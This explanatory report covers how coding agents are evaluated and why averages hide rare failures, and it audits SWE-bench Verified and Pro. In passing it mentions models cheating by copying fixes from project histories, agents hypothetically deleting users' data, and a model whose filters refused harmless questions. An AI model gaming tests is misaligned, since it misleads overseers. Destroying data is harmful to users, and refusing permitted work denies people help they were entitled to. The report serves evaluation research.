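# Reliability of code-generation models: measuring rare failures before and after release

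## How code-generation models are scored, and why an average hides rare failures

A code-generation model is a language model that writes computer programs. A user describes in ordinary words what the software should do, and the model writes the code piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from the likely continuations. The same request can therefore produce a working program the first time and a broken one the second. The model's reliability depends on how often its code fails and how much damage the failures do. Developers measure the failure rate with large sets of test problems, but the usual scores contain almost no information about damage and are too coarse to detect a failure that happens once in ten thousand attempts.

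Early code-generation models returned a single piece of text, such as one function, and the programmer did the rest. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in several steps. Given a bug report and access to a project, it searches the files, changes a few, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, sometimes for dozens of steps. This matters for safety because an agent with a command line can delete a folder before anyone has checked what it is doing, while code returned as text does no harm until someone runs it.

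### How tests grade an attempt

Most scoring of generated code uses unit tests, small programs that call the code with known inputs and check the answers. A typical problem asks for a function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list (counting from zero). For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the function must return 12. This example comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, along with a scoring method that later work adopted. They ran the code instead of comparing it with a reference solution because many different programs do the same job, and wrong programs were often closer to the reference than right ones by a standard measure of textual overlap.

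Agents are scored the same way on larger tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a real bug report from a Python project on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed.

In this report, a task is one programming problem or request, with the code and tools that come with it. A run is one attempt by a model at one task. A grader determines whether a run failed. It can be a test suite, a human reviewer or another model. Unit tests check the state of the code at the end of a run, but not the steps that led to it. An agent could delete an unrelated folder halfway through, then fix the bug and still pass. Anthropic suggests also grading the record of the agent's steps, but adds that in practice coding evaluations mostly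 rely on unit tests and a second model's assessment of code quality.

### Pass rate, pass@k and pass^k

The simplest score is the pass rate, the share of runs that pass the tests, averaged over tasks. It estimates how likely one attempt at a typical test problem is to work, but it hides large differences between problems. For example, Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single run of their model succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The mean of the three is about 0.36.

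Evaluators therefore run each task several times and report two further scores. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can generate ten candidates and keep whichever passes the tests. Chen and colleagues took the idea from earlier work and supplied the estimator now generally used. The second, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all k runs succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced it for settings where the user gets one attempt and expects it to work every time.

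If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and the runs are independent, then pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs, is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, is p^k. With p at 75% and three runs, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%. At k = 1 both scores equal the pass rate, and the gap between them widens as k grows. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026), one agent scored about 78% on pass@10 but only 36% on pass^10.

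Nobody knows p, so the evaluator has to estimate both scores from n runs of which c succeed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The formula for pass^k gives the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. The formula for pass@k gives one minus the share that contain only failures. With ten runs, seven successes and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups. Of these, 35 contain only successes and one contains only failures, so pass^3 is 29% and pass@3 is 99%. The benchmark's score is the average of such figures over its tasks.

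Putting the observed 0.7 straight into the formula for p, instead of counting, gives a pass^3 of 34%, which is too high. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, attribute the error to reuse, because the shortcut can count the same successful run twice in one group of three, where a new run is needed. On average, this makes a model look more consistent than it is. Chen and colleagues show that the matching shortcut for pass@k is also biased.

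The order of averaging also matters. A model that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest has a pass rate of 50%, as does a model that solves each task half of the time. But the first has a pass^3 of 50%, and the second has a pass^3 of 12.5%. Real agents fall in between. In the retail part of τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had a 61% chance of solving every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The agent therefore solved some tasks almost every time, and its failures were concentrated in the others.

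Pass^k measures consistency better than the pass rate does, but it hardly helps detect rare failures because k is small. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs on every task has a pass^8 of 99.92%, which few readers of a results table would question.

### How often against how badly

All of these scores count every failure equally. Two hypothetical coding agents each have a pass rate of 95%. Agent A's failures are all compile errors, which the programmer sees within seconds before asking again. Agent B mostly fails the same way, but in one run in a thousand it deletes data that the user wanted to keep. Over a million runs, each agent fails 50,000 times. Agent A's failures waste a good deal of time, but 1,000 of agent B's also destroy data, and some of those users will have had no backup.

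A benchmark of 500 tasks with one run each would probably not reveal the difference. The chance that agent B deletes nothing in 500 runs is 0.999^500, or about 61%. If a deletion occurs and the tests detect it, agent B loses one task out of 500, the same as it would for a missing bracket.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize accuracy scores in general for lumping harmless formatting errors together with deleted files. Borrowing from safety engineering, they measure how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how severe the breaches are, and multiply the two to get risk. Their experiments covered customer service and general assistance, so any application to code is by analogy.

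The product can give an agent with rare, serious breaches the same score as one with more frequent, trivial breaches. Rabanser and colleagues give a low-severity breach a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity breach a weight of 1. If deletions are agent B's only breaches, it earns a safety score of 0.999 out of 1, the same as an agent that commits a trivial breach in four runs out of a thousand. Hardly anyone who has lost a database would accept that one deletion is equivalent to four trivial breaches. Rabanser and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by keeping safety out of the overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

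Severe failures are those whose harm is large or hard to undo, and it seems better to count each kind separately. The failure rate is the number of failures of a stated kind divided by the number of runs, sessions or messages, and the unit needs to be stated every time. A deletion rate of 1 in 1,000 per run, which some people find tolerable, means that an agent deletes something in about one session in fifty if each session contains twenty runs.

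### What a clean test can establish

Suppose an evaluator counts only deletions and finds none in 500 runs. The textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With an observed p of zero, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests that no uncertainty remains. Milletarì and Kundu warn that getting the same result in every run does not establish a true probability of zero or one.

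If a model completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 3/n. With a true failure rate of p, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At any failure rate above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is less than 5%.

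Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, and described it as valid for n above 30. The rule gives the following results for a coding agent with one run per session.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this leaves room for in a million sessions |
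|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower, even zero. But after 500 clean runs, a developer still can't distinguish an agent that never deletes anything from one that would do so thousands of times in a million sessions. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 clean runs. If even one of those runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the developer can no longer make the claim. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 in 3/n becomes 4.6.

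Most existing test suites for AI systems are far too short to detect rare failures reliably. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to suites that test for harmful answers rather than bad code. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a suite of 313 prompts finds no failures 73% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 2,995 prompts, and the largest suite in the comparison had 2,100.

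Running 300,000 short prompts is expensive, but running a coding agent 300,000 times is much harder, because each run takes minutes and needs its own copy of a project. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues call plain sampling infeasible for very rare failures on a limited budget, even though they were working with school mathematics, where each run takes little compute. Rabanser and colleagues cite a stricter target from the US Federal Aviation Administration of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion flight hours without such an error.

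### When the bound fails

The 3/n bound holds if the runs are independent, the grader never misses a failure, and the test tasks come from the usage distribution, which is the mix of users, requests, code and permissions involved when a model is used after release. Tests of coding agents usually fall short of all three conditions, mostly in ways that make failures look rarer than they are.

Independence goes first, because evaluators like to run the same tasks again and again. Five hundred runs may be 50 tasks with ten runs each, and the tenth run at a task brings much less news than a first run at a new one. Milletarì and Kundu write the variance of an average pass rate as

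τ²/M + E[p(1 − p)] / (N × M)

where M is the number of tasks, N the number of runs per task, and τ² the spread of the true success probabilities between tasks. More runs shrink only the second term. In their simulated example of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the correct standard error is 0.073; an analyst who treats the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gets 0.025. Real data show gaps of the same size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports standard errors more than three times the naive ones on popular benchmarks with groups of related questions.

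Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this called Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives as 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1). Here n̄ is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 500 runs provide about as much information as 91 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to roughly 3.3%. A test with no failures provides no data for estimating ρ, so the cautious choice is to count the 50 tasks instead of the 500 runs, which puts the bound at 6%.

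Runs can also affect one another or fail for a shared reason. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the estimators for pass@k and pass^k are valid only when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Destructive actions (commands that delete or overwrite data the user wanted to keep) can violate this condition, because an agent that deletes a folder in one run cannot delete it again in the next unless someone has restored it. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic describes a setup in which as many as 6% of tasks failed because the computing environment crashed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. A run that crashes early never reaches the command that would have done the damage, so it should not count as clean.

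When a test does contain failures, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes comparing the scores observed over repeated runs with those expected under independence, and inspecting the runs before relying on them if the gap is large.

A grader that misses failures also weakens the bound. If it catches only a share d of the real failures, a clean test bounds the failure rate at 3/(n × d). A bound of 0.6% on deletions rises to 1.2% if the grader catches half of them, and to 6% if it catches a tenth. If the grader never looks outside the project folder, d is zero for failures elsewhere, and no number of clean runs can bound their rate. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a gap of this kind in τ-bench, where an agent can earn full marks after processing a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed.

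Audits of coding benchmarks have found that graders also reject correct work. When failures are rare, even a small share of false alarms adds a lot of review work. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, someone has to read about 1,000 alarms from 100,000 runs to find perhaps one real failure.

The mismatch between test tasks and real use is probably the most serious problem, because running the tests more times does not fix it. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the harder task makes up three quarters of users' requests, the agent's overall success rate is 35%. If it makes up only one quarter, the rate is 65%, even though the agent has not changed.

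A benchmark can miss severe failures entirely. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 sessions, a user with access to live data asks an agent to "clean up", and that the agent deletes something valuable in 1 out of 100 of those sessions. That is ten deletions per million sessions overall. A benchmark made of well-described bug reports in disposable copies of public projects contains no sessions of that sort, so it will record zero deletions even after three million runs.

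Anthropic advises teams with a released product to turn bug reports and support requests into test tasks, so that the tests reflect actual use. This is a good way to find faults, but it does not produce a failure rate, because the tasks over-represent problems that users noticed and reported. Estimating a rate requires either a random sample of real sessions or a known weight for each kind of task. Before release, a developer has neither for the new model, only records of how people used the previous one. Those records quickly become outdated if people give a better model wider permissions and check its work less.

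## Repeated runs on several kinds of task: the SWE Atlas benchmark

Most benchmarks for coding agents test little besides bug fixing, which is only part of what people use the agents for. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on three other kinds of work and ran every task three times. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, completed the benchmark in May 2026. The 284 tasks use code from 18 open-source projects. Professional software engineers wrote the requests and left many of them vague, as real users do.

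### Three kinds of task and their graders

The largest group is 124 questions about how a program behaves. In one, an email-forwarding service sometimes sends replies to the wrong user, and the agent has to find out why. It must run the service and report what it observed, as well as read the code. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, checks each answer against a list of about ten required points, and the answer passes only if it covers all of them. GPT-5.4 reproduced the misdirected replies but failed the task because it never tried a reply that matched no contact. According to Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard page, an agent also fails if it leaves changes in the code.

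In a further 90 tasks, the agent writes tests for existing code. The grader runs these tests on the working code, then again after replacing the relevant part with a stub that does nothing useful. The tests must pass the first time and fail the second, and the judge model checks that they cover the required cases. On one task, GPT-5.4 tested only a case where the correct function returns zero, so its tests also passed on a stub that always returns zero.

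The remaining 70 tasks involve refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. The project's tests must still pass, and the judge checks that the agent finished the job and removed what was no longer needed. If tests were the only grader, every model would pass 60–80% of these tasks. Pass rates on the judge's checklist are 15 to 40 points lower.

An agent fails a whole task if it misses one checklist item, so an inconsistent judge could make a consistent agent seem inconsistent. To check for this, Raghavendra and colleagues had Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 answers five times. Its verdicts were the same every time on 99.2% of the 510 checklist items. About four items varied, so at most four of the 30 answers could have changed between pass and fail.

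The benchmark leaves out infrastructure and operations work, where an agent is more likely to handle live data. Its scores therefore provide very little evidence about destructive actions, though they are useful for studying consistency.

### Scores over three runs

Raghavendra and colleagues tested 14 configurations, each a model combined with a harness (the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the output). Six used the model maker's own harness, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. The other eight used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. Each configuration attempted each of the 284 tasks three times, for a total of 852 runs. The table shows scores for ten of the configurations, in percent.

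| Model and harness | Pass@3 (possible range) | Pass rate | Pass^3 | Pass rate, questions | Pass rate, test writing | Pass rate, refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 51–72 | 43.5 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 44.4 | 44.3 |
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 48–67 | 41.9 | 29.2 | 40.3 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Codex | 44–64 | 37.4 | 24.3 | 32.6 | 39.0 | 42.4 |
| Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 41–59 | 34.9 | 22.9 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 35.6 |
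| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 40–66 | 31.6 | 14.4 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 31–48 | 25.2 | 13.9 | 16.0 | 31.2 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5.4, mini-SWE-agent | 43–56 | 38.0 | 28.9 | 36.3 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| GLM 5, mini-SWE-agent | 30–49 | 24.0 | 11.6 | 20.5 | 28.7 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 20–32 | 15.7 | 7.7 | 8.2 | 30.3 | 10.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 20–34 | 15.2 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 18.6 | 19.5 |

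Raghavendra and colleagues plot pass@3 without listing the values, but a range can be calculated from the other two scores. With Codex, GPT-5.4 solved each task an average of 1.30 times in three runs (3 × 0.435). The 29.2% of tasks that it solved all three times contribute 0.88 to that average (3 × 0.292). The remaining 0.43 comes from tasks that it solved once or twice. These tasks make up 21% of the benchmark if it solved them all twice, and 43% if it solved them all once. Adding the 29.2% gives a pass@3 between 51% and 72%.

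The paper reports that scores fall two- to threefold from pass@3 to pass^3. This is a fair summary of most configurations, but the table implies a fall of at least 3.3-fold for MiniMax M2.5 and only 1.5- to 1.9-fold for GPT-5.4 with mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.4's pass rate was more than five points higher with Codex than with mini-SWE-agent, but its pass^3 barely changed. If that difference isn't due to chance, Codex mostly helped with tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

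Pass rates also vary a lot by kind of task and by programming language. Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% of the test-writing tasks but only 8% of the questions, so its overall score depends heavily on how many of each the benchmark contains. GPT-5.4 with Codex passed 52% of runs on Python tasks and 17.5% on C and C++ tasks.

The paper gives pass^3 only for all 284 tasks together, but other benchmarks show similar gaps within a single kind of work. In Microsoft's *Test Generation* benchmark, where agents write a test that reproduces a reported bug, Opus 4.6 had a pass rate of 60.4% and a pass^5 of 37.6%. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which covers operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18 of 32 easy tasks at least once in three runs and 7 in all three. It solved 11 of 34 hard tasks at least once and 1 in all three.

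Newer models score higher. By October 2026, Opus 5 led the leaderboard for codebase questions with 63%, and GPT-6 Astra had 59%. The earlier Fable 5 scored only 39%, partly because its security filters blocked harmless questions and Scale Labs counts those refusals as failures. The leaderboard ranks models by pass rate alone.

### Why the spread matters

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 have similar pass rates in Claude Code, 32% and 35%, but Opus 4.6 solves 23% of tasks in all three runs, compared with 14% for Sonnet 4.6. In a hypothetical extreme case, model A solves each task with probability 0.9, while model B always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass rate of 90%, but pass^8, the probability of solving a task in all eight runs, is 0.9^8, or 0.43, for model A and 0.90 for model B. Model A does better on pass@8, the probability of solving a task at least once in eight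 runs, which is almost 1 for model A and still 0.90 for model B.

Which model is better depends on whether failures are caught. If a reliable test catches them, model A's user can try again and will probably succeed, while model B will keep failing on the same job. If nobody checks the results, model A may fail on a job that it did correctly the day before. Model B fails on the same jobs each time, so its users can learn to do those themselves.

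The same distinction determines how an evaluator could find a severe failure. If an agent has a small chance of deleting files on any task, enough runs on almost any set of tasks will reveal the failure. But the test has to include requests with a particular unusual feature if the agent deletes files only when that feature is present.

### More runs do not replace more tasks

Suppose an evaluator tests model B on 100 randomly chosen tasks. The standard error of its pass rate is 3 percentage points whether the evaluator runs each task once or a thousand times, because every repeat gives the same result. With 1,000 different tasks run once each, the standard error falls to just under 1 point.

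Real agents fall somewhere between models A and B. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and solved the other 35 in only some runs. Two sessions with four runs per task had nearly the same pass rate, 20.1% and 18.9%. Variation between runs of the same task accounted for 34% of the variance, and differences between tasks accounted for the rest.

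From these figures we can work out how precisely different tests would predict this agent's pass rate on new tasks of the same sort.

| Test | Total runs | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tasks, 4 runs each | 512 | ±5.9 points |
| 128 tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | ±5.6 points |
| 256 tasks, 2 runs each | 512 | ±4.4 points |
| 512 tasks, 1 run each | 512 | ±3.4 points |

Spreading the same 512 runs over more tasks would cut the estimate's error by over 40%, while even unlimited repeats on the original tasks would hardly reduce it. New tasks take more work than repeats, since someone has to write each one and build a grader for it.

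The case for using more tasks is even stronger when rare failures depend on the request. Suppose 1 in 1,000 real requests has a feature that always makes an agent delete something valuable. A test of 284 tasks, drawn at random from real requests, has a 75% chance of containing no such request. Running each task three times doesn't change that chance, but using 852 different tasks, which takes the same number of runs, lowers it to 43%.

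Repeated runs are still necessary for telling two models apart, and they help a developer check whether a new version beats the old one on a fixed set of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran six configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They estimated that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), apparently drawing on the same experiment, reports that the pass rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, which is more than many published improvements.

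Benchmark designers use only a few runs per task. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), DeepSWE uses four, and the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five.

### Error bars for grouped runs

Raghavendra and colleagues report a pass rate of 43.5%, plus or minus 3.3 points, for GPT-5.4 with Codex. This interval is calculated as if the 852 runs were independent, but they consist of three runs on each of 284 tasks. To allow for this grouping, an evaluator can average the three runs of each task, which gives 284 numbers that are each 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The standard error is the standard deviation of these numbers divided by √284, and 1.96 times the standard error is the half-width of the 95% interval.

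For GPT-5.4, the standard deviation is between 0.39 and 0.45, depending on how many tasks the agent solved once and how many twice, which gives an interval of ±4.5 to ±5.2 points. With three runs per task, grouping can widen an interval by a factor of at most √3 (about 1.7), which happens only if all three runs agree on every task. The clustered standard errors in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* are essentially the same calculation when every task has the same number of runs. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, computes the intervals from a table of individual results.

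To compare two agents on the same tasks, the evaluator should subtract one agent's average from the other's on each task and apply the same formula to the differences. This removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder for both agents.

Pass^3 scores also need error bars. Pass^3 gives only one yes-or-no result per task, so GPT-5.4's score of 29.2% has an uncertainty of about ±5.3 points, a range that includes GPT-5.3 Codex's 24.3%. On the June 2026 refactoring leaderboard, Scale Labs ranked six models joint first, with pass rates from 42% to 55%, because their intervals overlapped. Those intervals are about as wide as they would be for 210 independent runs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

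### Counting tests as runs

A cruder mistake is to treat the unit tests within one run as separate runs. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show how this distorts pass@k in *Beyond Pass@k*. The pass@k formula uses the number of runs, n, and the number of successes, c. If an agent submits one program that passes 4 of its 10 tests, setting n = 10 and c = 4 gives a pass@5 of 97.6%. A program that passes 2 of 5 tests gets 100%. But both programs failed their tasks, and an evaluator can't estimate pass@5 from one failed run.

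Jiang and colleagues also simulated three agents with eight runs per task. Mistakenly counting tests as runs gave scores of 96% to 98%, while counting actual runs gave 0% to 12.5%. They present this mistake as current practice but demonstrate it only in their own code. Because the agents were simulated, the size of the gap doesn't generalize to real benchmarks.

### Consistently wrong

A high pass^k means an agent is consistently right. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence of correctness, because an agent can be consistently wrong. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, ten from each of five Python projects. All four used mini-SWE-agent with the same instructions. Mehta recorded how often each agent submitted a patch (a set of changes to the code) and how often the patch passed the tests. If an agent submits a patch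 in all five runs of a task and none of the patches passes, Mehta calls this a silent semantic failure.

| Model | Runs with a submitted patch | Runs with a correct patch | Tasks with five wrong patches | Share of all failed runs on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 | 68% |
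| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 | 80% |

Ranking the models only by whether the agent finished its work would put GPT-5 first and Gemini last. This matters after release, when there is often no trustworthy test for each request. Gemini failed more visibly, sometimes by rereading the same files until it hit the 250-step limit.

In one task, a Python library converts a certain kind of table column when it shouldn't, and the fix is to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about it. GPT-5 made the same mistake. Mehta writes that the wrong patches for a task are nearly identical, but his numbers don't quite support this. GPT-5's wrong patches for the same task had an average textual overlap of 0.27, against 0.01 for patches from unrelated tasks, but patches for the same bug naturally share file and variable names, and GPT-5's patches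 across all tasks had an average similarity of 0.29. It seems more likely that the agent misreads the bug in the same way each time but writes somewhat different patches.

Even if a perfect grader picked the best of three runs, GPT-5 would solve only 58% of the tasks, up from 44%. Changing the prompt barely changed the share of correct patches, which went from 44.4% to 46.0% when GPT-5 was asked to explain the bug before editing, and to 44.0% when it was asked to write a failing test first. In another experiment, Mehta fixed the bugs in ten tasks before giving agents the original reports. With five runs per task, every model edited the already correct code in 60–90% of runs. An unnecessary edit is usually harmless, but a tendency to make unneeded changes is more worrying in an agent that can delete live data.

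Fifty tasks are too few for a precise ranking. Mehta's 95% interval for GPT-5 is 36% to 52%, which appears to account for variation between runs but not between tasks. Grouping by task widens the interval to roughly ±10 to ±13 points, so Gemini's 5-point lead over GPT-5 could easily be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5's 100% and 44% is far too large to be due to chance.

### Tasks that every model fails

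Different models also tend to fail on the same tasks. In Mehta's experiment, all four models failed the same eight of the 50 tasks in every run. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Molzam Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) gave 865 short programming tasks from four benchmarks to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and found 114 that all six failed. Each model attempted each task only once, so some might have succeeded on a second attempt.

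If the models had failed independently, their separate failure rates on the four benchmarks would imply about 22 shared failures. The actual number is five times as high. A developer who treats agreement between two models' solutions as a sign of success will therefore miss more errors than the separate failure rates suggest.

In some of the shared failures, the models misunderstood the task. One HumanEval task asks whether a string of square brackets contains a nested pair, and all six models treated it as the familiar problem of checking whether brackets balance. More often, the models chose a suitable approach but left out a step. Longer and more complicated solutions were associated with more failures on only one of the four benchmarks.

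In other cases the task was at fault. Two thirds of the shared failures (76 of 114) came from BigCodeBench-Hard, where many requests are vague and the tests accept only one interpretation. For example, a model might have to guess the column names for an output file, and fail because it chose different names from those in the tests. The otherwise weak Llama-3.3-70B failed the fewest tasks on this benchmark, 101 out of 148, against 109 for Claude Sonnet 4. In one task, Llama passed because it followed the literal wording of the request and went through every network address, while Claude failed because it skipped two reserved addresses, as programmers normally do.

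## When the tests are wrong: the audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified also has tests that accept only one reading of a vague request. For two years, it was the benchmark AI companies quoted most often for their coding agents. OpenAI built it in 2024 with the creators of the original SWE-bench, then stopped using it in February 2026 after auditing its tests. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the successor, SWE-bench Pro, for similar reasons. Faulty tests can shift an average score by many points, but they distort estimates of rare failures far more.

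### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

Each of the 500 tasks comes from a bug report or request that one of 12 open-source Python projects has already resolved. The agent gets the text of the report and the code from before the fix. It never sees the tests, which come from the same pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) as the human fix. Its patch has to pass the tests that failed before the fix, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* calls fail-to-pass, and those that already passed, which it calls pass-to-pass.

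The original programmers wrote the tests that SWE-bench uses to check their own fixes, and had no reason to make them accept different ones. OpenAI knew of this problem in 2024 and had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. It kept the 500 that seemed fair.

### Tests that reject correct patches

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit to determine whether the models or the tasks had caused the slowdown. The audit covered the 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

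The reviewers found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely hard or impossible for a person or a model to solve. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark, which would be 297 tasks.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require details that the request never mentions. One task is to make a diagram tool show Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the request doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for extra features. For example, one human fix corrected three bugs in the same mathematical function, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. The other seven tasks have miscellaneous faults.

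The 16% is probably a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. The tests for those tasks can be passed, since o3 passed them, but they may still reject other correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research institute that does its own runs of the benchmark, had earlier judged the benchmark's error rate relatively low.

If an agent solved every sound task and failed all 82 faulty ones, it would score 83.6%. But some models pass faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which made OpenAI suspect that the answers were in the model's training data. One of these tasks requires a new setting called `edit_only`, which the request doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework used in the task, had added such a setting around version 4.1. A programmer who follows Django's releases might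 know that too, so this example is weak evidence that the model had memorized the benchmark.

OpenAI's other experiment is more convincing. It gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns per task to get details of the solution from three other models. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected pattern for checking usernames, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks. OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks, so the effect on scores is unknown.

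Press (2026), a co-author of SWE-bench, argues that public data don't make such benchmarks invalid, because models score about 0% when a benchmark first appears. This is good evidence that the early models hadn't memorized the answers. But the answers have had many more chances to enter the training data of models trained two or three years later, and low early scores don't show that the tests are correct.

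### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommends, comes from Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, engineers added missing requirements to the requests and checked the tests by hand. The public tasks come from projects whose licenses discourage companies from training on the code. Even so, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

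In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks are broken. An automated filter examined the requests, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Coding agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken (27.4% of the public set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

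By these counts, only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers are right. It may have guessed the hidden requirements, remembered the solutions or benefited from tests that were too easy. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models cheated by copying fixes from the projects' records of past changes.

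*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, gives a lower figure: it classifies 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable, mostly because of ambiguous requests or tests that require particular names. The auditor reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply. In late October 2026, Scale's page for the benchmark still had no response to OpenAI's audit.

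Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published its overall findings without saying which tasks it had judged faulty, so nobody else can recalculate the scores with those tasks removed. He wants every published score to come with a record of the audit and a second score on the cleaner tasks. This seems reasonable, especially because OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audits. The Decoder points out that a contaminated benchmark can inflate rivals' scores, which gives OpenAI a motive to discredit it.

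### Tests that accept bad patches

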